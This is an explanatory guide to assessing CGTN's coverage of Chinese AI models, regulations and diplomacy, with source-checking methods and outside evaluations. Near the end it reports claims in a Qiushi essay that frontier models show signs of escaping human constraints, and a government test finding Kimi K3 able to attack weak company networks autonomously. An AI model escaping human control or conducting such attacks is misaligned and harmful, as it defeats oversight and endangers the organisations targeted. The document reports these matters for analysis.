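# CGTN Sci-Tech as a source on Chinese artificial intelligence

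## What CGTN Sci-Tech is, who controls it and how to identify an item

CGTN Sci-Tech is the science and technology section of the English-language website of China Global Television Network (CGTN), the international division of the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV). CGTN's coverage of artificial intelligence includes new Chinese models, official statistics, regulation and diplomacy, and much of it appears under World, Business or Opinions instead of Sci-Tech. Readers abroad may also find CGTN's text on a university's web page or in a press release.

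How much to rely on an item depends partly on who controls the outlet, which is the same for every page. It also depends on whether the content came from a CGTN reporter, a ministry, a news agency or an outside professor.

### Who controls it

CCTV opened an all-English channel in 2000, renamed it CCTV News in 2010, and relaunched its foreign-language channels as CGTN on 31 December 2016. On 21 March 2018 the Chinese leadership merged CCTV, CGTN and the two national radio networks into a state company, China Media Group. The group is formally under the State Council, China's cabinet, but the Communist Party's Publicity Department leads it. The department, whose Chinese name also translates as "Propaganda Department", oversees the country's media. The Sci-Tech section is part of CGTN, so it also comes under the department's leadership.

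The Chinese state has published some of what it wants from its media on AI. In 2017 the State Council issued a plan to make China the leading AI power by 2030. *On the use of pride, hope and fear* (Van Noort, 2022), a study of CGTN's videos about AI, quotes the plan's passage on guiding public opinion, which calls for "timely publicity of new progress in AI, new results" from traditional and new media. The purpose stated in the Chinese original, to make the healthy development of AI a consensus across society, is broader than the English rendering suggests.

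The instruction addresses media in general, and the quoted passage does not mention CGTN or foreign audiences. It shows that publicising AI progress is state policy, which is a reason to expect good news to be over-represented. It is not evidence that anyone ordered a particular article, let alone that the article is false.

Two foreign governments have ruled on who controls CGTN. On 4 February 2021 Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, withdrew CGTN's British licence because the company that held it, Star China Media, had no editorial responsibility for the channel. Ofcom also refused to transfer the licence to a CGTN company because the application lacked crucial information and the Communist Party ultimately controlled the company, which disqualified it under UK law. The Chinese foreign ministry objected that the decision was political.

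In December 2018, the US Department of Justice determined that CGTN's American branch had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act as an agent of the Chinese government and the Communist Party. The branch registered in February 2019. Its director, Ma Jing, wrote in the filing that it had editorial independence from the state and worked much like other news media. A month later she was summoned back to China.

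Neither decision was about the accuracy of CGTN's science reporting. Ofcom did judge content in separate cases, and in March 2021 it fined CGTN a total of £225,000 over its coverage of the Hong Kong protests and its broadcast of "confessions" by detainees who had not stood trial. Those findings are serious, but they are only limited evidence about Sci-Tech, because the Party has far more at stake in those subjects than in most technology stories.

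Little is public about the desk. As of February 2025 its head was Yang Zhao, who was in charge of CGTN's science, technology and environmental coverage, according to his author's note in *Catalyst DeepSeek* (Yang, 2025). He also founded Tech It Out, a CGTN studio that makes science documentaries. *Catalyst DeepSeek* is a three-part commentary on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, timed for the AI summit in Paris that month. CGTN's editors introduced Yang as a "technology reporter and commentator" and told readers that DeepSeek was "undoubtedly" making China's solutions the focal point of the summit. Yang therefore runs the news coverage and also writes opinion on the same companies, so his name on a page does not show whether it is news or opinion.

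### Identifying an item

CGTN's AI items fall into four kinds. A staff report rests on material that a CGTN journalist gathered. A relayed item passes on a ministry statement, agency text, company announcement or foreign interview with little reporting added. A video usually comes with only a few lines of text, and an opinion piece argues a case, whether its author is an outsider or on the staff. Four checks are usually enough to sort them:

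1. Read the section label. "Opinions" is informative. "World" or "Technology" gives a subject area at most, and leaves open who did the reporting.
2. Read the byline. A person's name suggests a staff report, a video or a commentary. A bare "CGTN" should make a reader suspect a relayed item.
3. Find the source of the main claim, and look for an agency credit at the head or foot of the text. If the only source is "a report", search for the headline and the opening sentence to see who else published them, and when.
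4. Look for an editor's note or a disclaimer.

A disclaimer identifies an item as opinion, but an item without one may also be opinion. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) carries a note that the article reflects the author's opinions "and not necessarily the views of CGTN". Yang's commentary is also opinion, but its editor's note has no such sentence. The note on Xiao Qian's article also gives her post at Tsinghua University and describes her as a special commentator for CGTN, so she is not an outsider to the network.

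### The DeepSeek video

*DeepSeek disrupts AI industry with rapid rise* (Spellman, 2025) is a video report by CGTN correspondent Jim Spellman, dated 29 January 2025, the week DeepSeek's new model unsettled technology shares. CGTN labels it World, so a reader who browsed only Sci-Tech could miss it. In the three sentences of accompanying text, Spellman calls DeepSeek "the hottest thing in tech" and says it is moving markets and making experts rethink the future of AI, but he names no expert and gives no figure.

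This item is a staff video, and the text promotes it. The text alone supports very little, so anyone who wants to cite the item for a fact has to watch the video and cite the person Spellman interviews. Spellman's claim that few people had heard of DeepSeek a week earlier may be true of the general public, but Yang wrote eleven days later that industry insiders had been watching the company for some time and that many of its innovations dated from early 2024.

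### The report of 700 million users

The second item, CGTN's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), takes longer to identify. It appeared on the afternoon of 30 September 2026 under the label Technology, with "CGTN" as its byline. Its opening sentence attributes the number of users to "a report released on Tuesday".

A search for the headline leads to the state news agency Xinhua, which published *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) at 19:56 the evening before, with the same headline and an identical opening sentence. The CGTN page is therefore a relayed item. Xinhua also attributes the report to the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state organisation that administers the .cn domain, and adds that more than 50 percent of people now use generative AI.

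The Chinese coverage is closer to the source. Xinhua's Chinese article on the same announcement, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026), gives the report's title, 《生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2026）》, roughly "Report on the Development of Generative AI Applications (2026)". Wang also describes the 700 million figure as 据测算, "by estimate", a qualifier the English version omits. A smaller difference is that Wang describes an all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 "cards", a word that covers AI accelerators of any type, while the English version calls them "graphics processing units".

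The fullest account is CCTV News' *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026). CCTV's reporter describes the report as drawing on new survey data and breaks down what people use the tools for: 76.0 percent of users ask them questions, 47.8 percent process images or video, 37.6 percent work on text, and 32.5 percent produce work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. The article also claims that the top six models on a global usage ranking all come from Chinese teams, but it does not identify the ranking, so that claim would need to be traced separately.

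None of these three accounts gives a sample size or explains who counts as a user, so the total may or may not include someone who tried a chatbot once in the spring. Readers have to look for these details in CNNIC's report itself, which they can search for by its Chinese title.

An earlier official figure allows a partial check. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) put the number of users at 602 million in December 2025, or 42.8 percent, after growth of 141.7 percent in a year. Dividing 602 million by 42.8 percent gives about 1.41 billion, so the percentage is of the whole population, not of internet users. Half of that population is about 700 million, so "over 50 percent" and "over 700 million" are consistent.

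The same numbers imply about 249 million users at the end of 2024. China would then have added some 353 million users in 2025 and, if the new total is only a little above 700 million, roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026, so growth seems to have slowed a good deal. This comparison assumes that CNNIC counted users the same way both times, which it may not have done, since the newer figure comes from a separate publication. Neither Xinhua nor CCTV made this comparison in September, and the milestone in the headline gives the impression that growth has not slowed.

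CGTN, CCTV, China National Radio and Xinhua all depend on one CNNIC report, so their agreement confirms only that CNNIC published the number. All four are state media. The first three belong to the same company, and China National Radio reposted the CCTV article. CNNIC also has close ties to the government. In the preface to *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), CNNIC's regular statistical report on the Chinese internet, the unit that issued the September report thanks the industry ministry, the statistics bureau and the Communist Youth League for their guidance. However, CNNIC has run these surveys since 1997, and there is no specific reason to think that it invented the figure. A careful writer would cite it as CNNIC's mid-2026 estimate and not mention CGTN.

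### CGTN text on other sites

Chinese universities repost CGTN items, and readers who see the university's name may not realise that the text came from CGTN. A Tsinghua centre put Xiao's article on its own site in July 2026 but kept the disclaimer, so a careful reader can still see that it began as a CGTN opinion piece.

A page from Fudan University in Shanghai is harder to classify. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) is a selection of remarks that Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance compiled from CGTN interviews. The link to the original leads to the Chinese platform WeChat, not to CGTN's website. The five speakers, including a UN official and the head of a German research institute, welcome a new Chinese-led AI organisation or the prospect of closer cooperation. All five had just taken part in a forum the centre hosted, and one of them, Chen Zhimin,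 is the centre's executive director and a vice president of Fudan. The quotations may well be accurate, but the centre invited the speakers and chose which of their remarks to publish, so the page is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

CGTN also distributes its own material as press releases. CGTN's *China vows to make AI a driver for shared prosperity* (2026) appears on the website of the Australian Associated Press, a news agency, and opens like a feature story, with a Pakistani meteorologist praising a Chinese forecasting system. Readers can identify it as a press release from the headline, which begins with "CGTN:", and the dateline, which contains "PRNewswire", the name of a commercial service that distributes releases for the organisations that write them. Its appearance on the agency's website does not mean that the agency's journalists reported or checked the story.

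AI chatbots may be another route, though the evidence is about state media as a whole. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) measures how concentrated online news ownership is in 77 countries and examines which outlets AI systems cite. Its finding on language comes from Search Arena, a smaller data set of questions that people in 16 countries asked chatbots with web search. Among citations to a country's own outlets, 16.7 percent went to state-controlled media when the question was in the country's own language, compared with 6.0 percent when it was in English. Russia and China account for most of the gap. Chinese state-controlled outlets received 2.5 times as many citations from Mandarin questions as from English ones.

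These totals cover all the outlets that a separate census, the State Media Monitor, classes as state-controlled, so they are not a finding about CGTN specifically. Carragher found no preference for state-controlled media in a larger collection of answers, based mainly on English questions, and he presents the AI results as hypotheses to test with later data. Someone who asks a chatbot in English about Chinese AI is closer to the 6.0 percent case. If the answer links to CGTN, the same four checks apply to the linked page.

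## Checking its reports on Chinese AI models

Even when the author of an item is known, a reader needs the company's own documents and, where they exist, outside tests to check its claims about a model. Both exist for DeepSeek and for Kimi, the model family of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, so a reader can check much of CGTN's reporting on them.

### What CGTN has published

Eleven CGTN items give a partial view of its coverage. Eight of them, including Spellman's video and Yang's three commentaries, appeared between 29 January and 28 February 2025, just after DeepSeek became famous for R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. The other three are articles on Kimi K2 from July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 from April 2026, and an undated video. Searches turned up no CGTN item on the two big releases of summer 2026, Kimi K3 and the final version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and none devoted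 to Qwen, the model family of the technology company Alibaba, though CGTN may have covered them.

Three of the eleven are labelled "China", one "World" and one "Opinions", and the other six show no section label. None is labelled "Sci-Tech", so it is better to search CGTN by the model's name than to browse the Sci-Tech section.

In these items, CGTN mostly cites the companies themselves and commentators. Andy Mok, a researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, appears twice in less than three weeks. He is the only person cited in the text of CGTN's *China's DeepSeek challenges AI economics with cost-cutting innovation* (2025) and a guest in its panel discussion *Shaking the tech world* (2025). The other guests include a fellow of another think tank, a professor and the chair of a student-union forum at the London School of Economics. CGTN introduces none of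 them as having tested the model.

CGTN had no special access to DeepSeek either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a television report whose transcript a Chinese university reposted, Liu (2025) stood outside the company's building in Hangzhou and told viewers that its staff "still can't talk to us" about new products. Yang's quotes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, come from earlier interviews. So in early 2025 CGTN depended on the same public documents as everyone else for most facts about the models.

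Three themes recur: low cost, openness and catching up with the United States. CGTN's *DeepSeek's AI breakthrough* (2025) covers the first two and promises a narrower "AI divide" for Africa. It credits R1's reasoning to "pure deep learning methods", probably a garbled reference to reinforcement learning (training by reward), since practically every modern language model uses deep learning. In the undated video *China's AI ascent*, Zhou describes China as "rewriting the rules" and its advances as "believed to offer a blueprint", without naming anyone who believes it. Yang is more cautious, crediting state policy with an important part in DeepSeek's rise but admitting that it is hard to trace a particular breakthrough to a policy. He also writes that DeepSeek's success does not mean China has surpassed the US.

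The openness theme is largely accurate for DeepSeek and Kimi, which have open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download and run the trained parameters. CGTN usually calls these models "open-source", a term that many people reserve for models whose training data and code are also public. The theme is out of date for Alibaba. CGTN listed it in July 2025 among the Chinese firms with open models, but *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba now keeps the weights of its strongest Qwen models closed and releases only less capable ones.

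### Four checks

Most of what CGTN reports about a model is a claim about cost or performance. Four questions cover nearly all such claims:

1. Who measured it? Usually the company did, and the words "the company said" matter.
2. Against which rival, and which version of it? Models with almost the same name can differ a great deal, and "leading models" means something different every few months.
3. What does the figure exclude?
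4. Does an outside test exist, and is it a test of the same version?

CGTN's *China's Moonshot AI launches 1T-parameter model, open-sourced at release* (2025) does fairly well on these checks. It attributes the performance claims to Moonshot and names one rival, DeepSeek's V3, though it describes the American models only as "from companies such as Anthropic". The headline figure of one trillion parameters needs the third check, and the article includes the necessary details. Kimi K2 is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some parts of the network for each piece of text, so only 32 billion parameters, about 3 percent, are active at a time.

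In the fourth check, a reader could confuse two versions of Kimi K2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, concluded in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer at its release. But Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, four months after the K2 in CGTN's article, so the evaluation does not confirm the July claim.

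### The training-cost claim

The best-known figure about DeepSeek is the cost of training a leading model, less than $6 million. It comes from the company's own paper. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, the general-purpose model that preceded R1. DeepSeek's researchers multiplied the total hours the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which were made to comply with US export limits on China.

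| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The figures are consistent with one another. The researchers report 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. On their cluster of 2,048 chips, that would take about 54 days, which fits their statement that pre-training took less than two months.

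They also state what the total leaves out: the cost of earlier research and of "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Ablation experiments are trial runs in which researchers remove or change one component to see what difference it makes, and a laboratory may do a great many of them before the final run. Two more limits follow from the method. Since $2 is an assumed rental price, the total does not tell anyone what DeepSeek paid for its chips. The table also has no line for building the R1-series model that the researchers used in post-training, when they distilled its reasoning into V3, that is, trained V3 on the other model's outputs. (This was DeepSeek's own model, so it is a separate matter from the dispute over whether Chinese companies distilled American ones.)

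An outside calculation supports DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to a model of V3's reported size and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours, roughly 10 percent below DeepSeek's figure. Its dollar estimate is much lower, $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing; at $2 an hour, the same hours would cost $5 million. The calculation makes it hard to argue that the published hours are absurdly low, but it only tests plausibility, since the formulas start from the size that DeepSeek itself reported.

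Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. Global Neighbours' *Answering the Nine Crucial Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, a repost of a commentary from the Chinese business publication Caixin, relays an estimate that the company had invested more than $500 million in GPUs alone. That is about 90 times the V3 figure, but the two are compatible because the V3 figure covers the cost of a single training run at rental rates, while the company can use the GPUs for many runs and for serving customers.

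In the first of his February 2025 articles, Yang writes that R1 had "only a fraction of the training costs of its Western counterparts", and he calls V3's training costs "incredibly low". He gives no cost figures for DeepSeek or any Western company, so readers cannot work out the fraction. He also applies the comparison to R1, although the published total is for V3. At the end, he promises a sequel explaining how DeepSeek reduced its training costs.

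In the sequel, Yang explains the mixture-of-experts design, a method for compressing the model's memory, the use of less precise numbers, and low-level programming to work around the H800's slower links between chips. He cites the technical report to show that DeepSeek used H800s, but leaves out the dollar total, the GPU-hours and the exclusions, which are in the same report. He avoids the common mistake of presenting $5.6 million as everything DeepSeek spent. His two articles are a useful introduction to why V3 was cheap to train, but are no use as a source for what the training cost.

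CGTN's text on Mok's remarks is weaker. It says DeepSeek cut "standard 32-bit model training to just 8 bits without sacrificing performance". DeepSeek's researchers describe a mixed-precision method, in which only part of the calculation runs in 8 bits, and they compare it with 16-bit training. The saving is therefore smaller than a drop from 32 bits to 8 suggests.

### The DeepSeek V4 claim

The most recent CGTN article to check is *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026), which covers the preview version of V4 that DeepSeek released on 24 April. V4 comes in two sizes, Pro and the cheaper Flash. According to CGTN, DeepSeek said that V4 Pro had reached the highest level among available open-source models and was on par with leading closed-source systems "in several areas".

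CGTN makes clear that DeepSeek made the measurement, but the article names no rival model or benchmark, so readers have nothing to look up. Other parts have no source, such as the remark that the release is "seen as" challenging Nvidia's dominance. CGTN also describes the longer context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, as "nearly a tenfold increase in processing capacity". The context grew from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, a little under eightfold, and a longer context does not by itself mean that a model processes text faster or better.

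NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, an outside test of the preview, found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier on a suite of benchmarks. This does not strictly contradict DeepSeek, because a model can match the leaders in several areas and trail them overall, but it does correct the impression that CGTN's article leaves. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and so has a national interest of its own, but it ran the tests itself and published a result specific enough for others to dispute.

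DeepSeek released the final version, V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes a company "aiming to regain ground against fast-moving domestic rivals", among them Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance. It also reports that Flash had unexpectedly beaten the April preview of Pro in several independent tests. CGTN's April article mentions only one competitor, Nvidia, so its readers would not learn about this domestic competition from it. CAISI's result is for the April preview, so it does not show how good the August version is.

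CGTN does sometimes mention domestic competition. Its 2025 article on Kimi K2, written "with input from Reuters", reports in the first sentence that Moonshot was trying to reclaim its position in the local market. The themes of the April article also appear outside state media. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, covered the same release for the American magazine *Fortune* under a headline about low prices and support from Huawei chips.

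The low prices did not last. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) lists what developers pay to use the model through DeepSeek's servers. During peak hours on the Chinese working day, the price of a million tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27 for output (350 percent) and from 3 yuan to 9 for new input (200 percent). The 1,100 percent in the headline applies only to "cached" input, text that the system has already processed, which rose from 0.025 yuan to 0.3. Off-peak prices are half as high. The third check is therefore as useful for an independent outlet's headline as for CGTN's. Still, even the smallest of these increases makes April's line about DeepSeek's "reputation for strong cost-performance" a poor guide to the model's current price.

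### Kimi K3 and outside tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports the company's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, applies similar wording to one task, optimising the code that runs on AI chips.

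The same article reports three outside results. Arena.ai ranked K3 first at building web interfaces, Vals AI placed it second overall behind Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot claimed that K3 substantially beat those last two models, both American, at the chip-code task. The outside results are strong, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until 27 July, so at first nobody outside the company could run the model independently.

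Government institutes have also tested the security of Chinese models, but Yang's three commentaries and CGTN's articles on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 contain nothing about such tests, data protection or censorship in the models' answers. The short texts accompanying Spellman's, Mok's and Zhou's videos don't cover these subjects either, though the videos may. Yang could have mentioned that Italy's data-protection authority had blocked DeepSeek's app and that Australia had banned it from government devices, since both happened before his series appeared on 9 February 2025.

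Later that year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that censorship in the models could pose risks to developers and users. The cost finding is about using the models, so it bears on the theme of low cost but doesn't contradict the V3 training figures.

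The most recent government test of a DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model appears to be a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability, which CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly carried out in July 2026. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in developing a working attack on software. According to NIST, that put it ahead of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for such work in June.

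The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network in a fixed sequence of steps. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. NIST has since posted a notice on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. That notice is worth checking before citing the K3 result as the most recent on Chinese models.

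How far the best Chinese models trail the American ones depends on the model and the measure. CAISI estimated that the DeepSeek preview in April was eight months behind. In July, Shen put the gap after K3 at "a matter of weeks" in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, an article in the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*. The private rankings from K3's launch make a short gap believable for general tasks, but the simulated attack shows a much wider one in hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As of early December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models, whose weights are closed.

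## Checking its reports on Chinese AI rules and AI diplomacy

Outsiders can test a model, but they can check CGTN's report on a regulation or speech only against the official text. CGTN is closer to its source here than when it reported from outside DeepSeek's locked door, because it belongs to the state that writes the rules. It mostly reports officials' statements correctly. The main risk is omission, since a report can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the clause that matters most to someone using a Chinese chatbot.

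The first step is to find the official text. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator behind most Chinese AI rules, publishes them on its website, and English translations of the main ones are easy to find. The next step is to identify the type of document, which the Chinese title usually shows. A 法 is a law from the national legislature, while 办法 ("measures") and 规定 ("provisions") are usually binding regulations from ministries. 征求意见稿 marks a draft open for comment. A 计划 is a plan and a 倡议 is an initiative, and neither normally binds a company. The third step is to compare each article of the text with CGTN's report and note what the report leaves out. The last is to read an account from outside state media. Law firms are a good choice because their clients have to comply with the rules.

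### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's basic rules for chatbots are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. CGTN covered them twice, on the day of their release in *China moves to regulate AIGC services, starting August 15* (2023) and a month later in *China's new rules on generative AI go into effect* (2023).

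| Articles | Content | CGTN, 13 July | CGTN, 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aims, including national security and the public interest | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion of state power | No | No |
| 5–6 | State support for innovation and cooperation | No | Yes |
| 7 | Training data: lawful sources, copyright, consent, quality | Yes | No |
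| 8 | Clear rules for labelling training data | Yes | No |
| 17 | Security assessment and filing of algorithms with the regulator | No | No |
| 18–21 | Complaints, inspections, action against foreign services, penalties | No | No |

The details CGTN reports match the text. It correctly counts seven ministries behind the measures, while CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, counts eight. But CoinGeek quotes the ban on content that incites people to subvert state power, which neither CGTN article mentions. At most, they include "national security" in a list of aims, without explaining the duties on what a chatbot may say. Neither article names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as one of the seven ministries.

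These are short news stories about rules with 24 articles, so some omission is unavoidable. But the political clause could be reported in English. Shine's *China issues temporary rules for generative AI services*, from Shanghai's Party-controlled newspaper group, reported that services had to be in line with socialist values and that providers needed security assessments and algorithm filings before launch. Shine slightly overstated the second point, because Article 17 applies only to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, though most public chatbots fit that description. It is unknown whether CGTN's editors avoided the clause or just ran out of room.

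Article 4 is also relevant to the coverage of models because it applies to the services that DeepSeek and Moonshot offer to the public in China. It is therefore a legal reason for the censorship that CAISI warned about in DeepSeek's models.

The August article has a different problem. CGTN compared a binding Chinese regulation with a European draft and a voluntary American framework as if all three were alike. It wrote that the European Parliament had "approved the EU AI Act" in June 2023, but the Parliament adopted only its negotiating position that month and held its final vote in March 2024.

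The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) found that the final measures softened some of the duties in the April draft and gave "equal importance to development and security". CGTN's emphasis in August on support for industry therefore has a basis in the text of the measures.

### The 2025 rules on labelling

CGTN did better on the rules for labelling AI-generated content, apart from one word. Its *China introduces AI content labeling guidelines to curb misinformation* (2025), which it credits to Xinhua, calls them "guidelines" in the headline and opening sentence, which makes them sound optional. Further down, it says they "mandate" labels and prohibit anyone from removing them. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) confirms that the rules are binding, since the regulator issued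 final measures together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

By the time the rules took effect, on 1 September 2025, CGTN was calling them regulations. *China enforces new rules on labeling AI-generated content* (2025) explains that platforms must check content before publishing it and add a warning to anything they suspect is AI-generated. It quotes a law scholar, Zhang Jiyu, who says platforms may wrongly flag original work and creators need protection against this. It also gives the regulator's own figures for an enforcement campaign that began in April: over 3,500 AI products dealt with, more than 960,000 pieces of content removed and about 3,700 accounts penalised. These figures are useful as a measure of enforcement activity, but they are little help in estimating how much unlabelled content remained.

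CGTN says that content must be "explicitly or implicitly labeled", which could suggest that a company may choose between a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's data. Inside Privacy describes both explicit and implicit obligations, so a company that followed CGTN's wording and used only one type of label could break the rules.

### The promised AI law and the *Qiushi* warning

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, held a news conference on the new five-year plan. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), roughly "China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation", noted that the country still had no national law specifically on AI.

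State media led instead with "AI Plus", the programme to spread AI through the economy. It is the subject of the headline and summary of both China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) and a report by the Hindi service of China's state radio, CRI (2026). The CRI report also says that China leads the world in developing and applying AI. CRI belongs to the same company as CGTN.

A brief search found no English report by CGTN on the promised legislation, though one may exist. An editor could have fairly passed over the promise because it was not new. 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026), from a Chinese business newspaper, reports that the same NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster AI legislation on 7 July. An NDRC spokesman repeated the promise later that month, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The November statement seems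 to have added only the description of the legislation as basic and comprehensive. It is still a statement of intent from an agency that does not pass laws, so it would be wrong to cite it as a law or even as a bill.

The other notable text of that month was *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

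jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relays the view of the China analyst Matt Sheehan that this is the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same essay cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and that *Qiushi* does not call for slowing down. The warning also takes up a single sentence. Much of the rest concerns deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, autonomous weapons, the gap between rich and poor countries, and export controls by "certain countries". An English summary that quoted only the sentence about survival would be guilty of omission too.

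The same brief search found no English CGTN report on the essay. This is weak evidence, and CGTN does not avoid the subject. Its September 2025 article on labelling ends with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton comparing AI to a tiger cub that may kill its owner when it grows up. On the day of the NDRC's news conference, CGTN's *Expert* (2026) quoted Cyrus Hodes, founder of AI Safety Connect, who called AI "more powerful than nuclear" and saw a major role for China in setting safety standards.

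In both cases, a foreign guest raises the alarm. Chinese officials have concerns too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. Searching in Chinese is a safer way to find the Party's own words on loss of control.

### What China has proposed and who has signed

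China's AI diplomacy uses a series of similar names for documents with very different force.

| Date | Step | Who adopted or signed it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China alone | Nothing binding; a statement of principles |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | The Assembly, by consensus, with 143 co-sponsors | Not legally binding |
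| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC, where China also proposed WAICO | No foreign signatories needed | Nothing binding; recommendations and a proposal |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | 29 founding countries | Setting up an organisation; further duties depend on the agreement's text |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC | China alone | Political pledges of training and cooperation centres |

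The resolution has the widest support of the five. China introduced it, and the following September its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an action plan for capacity-building, according to Lingua Sinica's *Activity Type*, a listing of China-linked AI forums. That December, China and Zambia set up a "Group of Friends" at the UN to continue the work, and representatives of more than 80 countries attended the first meeting. A report that counts attendees as supporters of China's principles deserves suspicion, because countries can attend a meeting without accepting those principles.

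The 2025 action plan makes recommendations, but it is easy to mistake for an agreement. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) takes its summary of the plan from the state broadcaster's website. In that summary, the plan "calls for" open sharing of technology, "encourages" joint research and "advocates" policies that favour innovation, wording that creates no duties.

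The 2026 agreement is different because other states signed it. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), an article in The Strategist on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) website, names Pakistan, Russia, Malaysia and Indonesia among the 29 signatories. Neither the article nor the CGTN interviews that Fudan University reposted set out members' obligations, so a careful writer would look for these in the agreement, along with voting rules and funding, and check whether each signatory has ratified it.

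Xi's pledges are specific enough to check. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Danil Kerimi, who holds an oversight post at the UN's intellectual-property agency, told CGTN that the training figure was "a real number, one that will have to be met". It is also a small number, because 1,000 places a year shared among well over 100 developing countries is fewer than ten for each.

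### How CGTN presents the diplomacy

The most detailed CGTN text on the original proposal is a July 2025 commentary by Xu, *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*. It describes a technology-sharing platform, a rapid response unit, votes for companies and a compensation fund financed by a royalty on commercial AI revenue. Xu cites no document for any of these, and the city government's list of highlights from the same conference does not mention WAICO. The commentary carries the same disclaimer as Xiao's, so it is evidence of how one CGTN commentator imagined the organisation. These features would need to be found in the 2026 agreement before being cited as fact.

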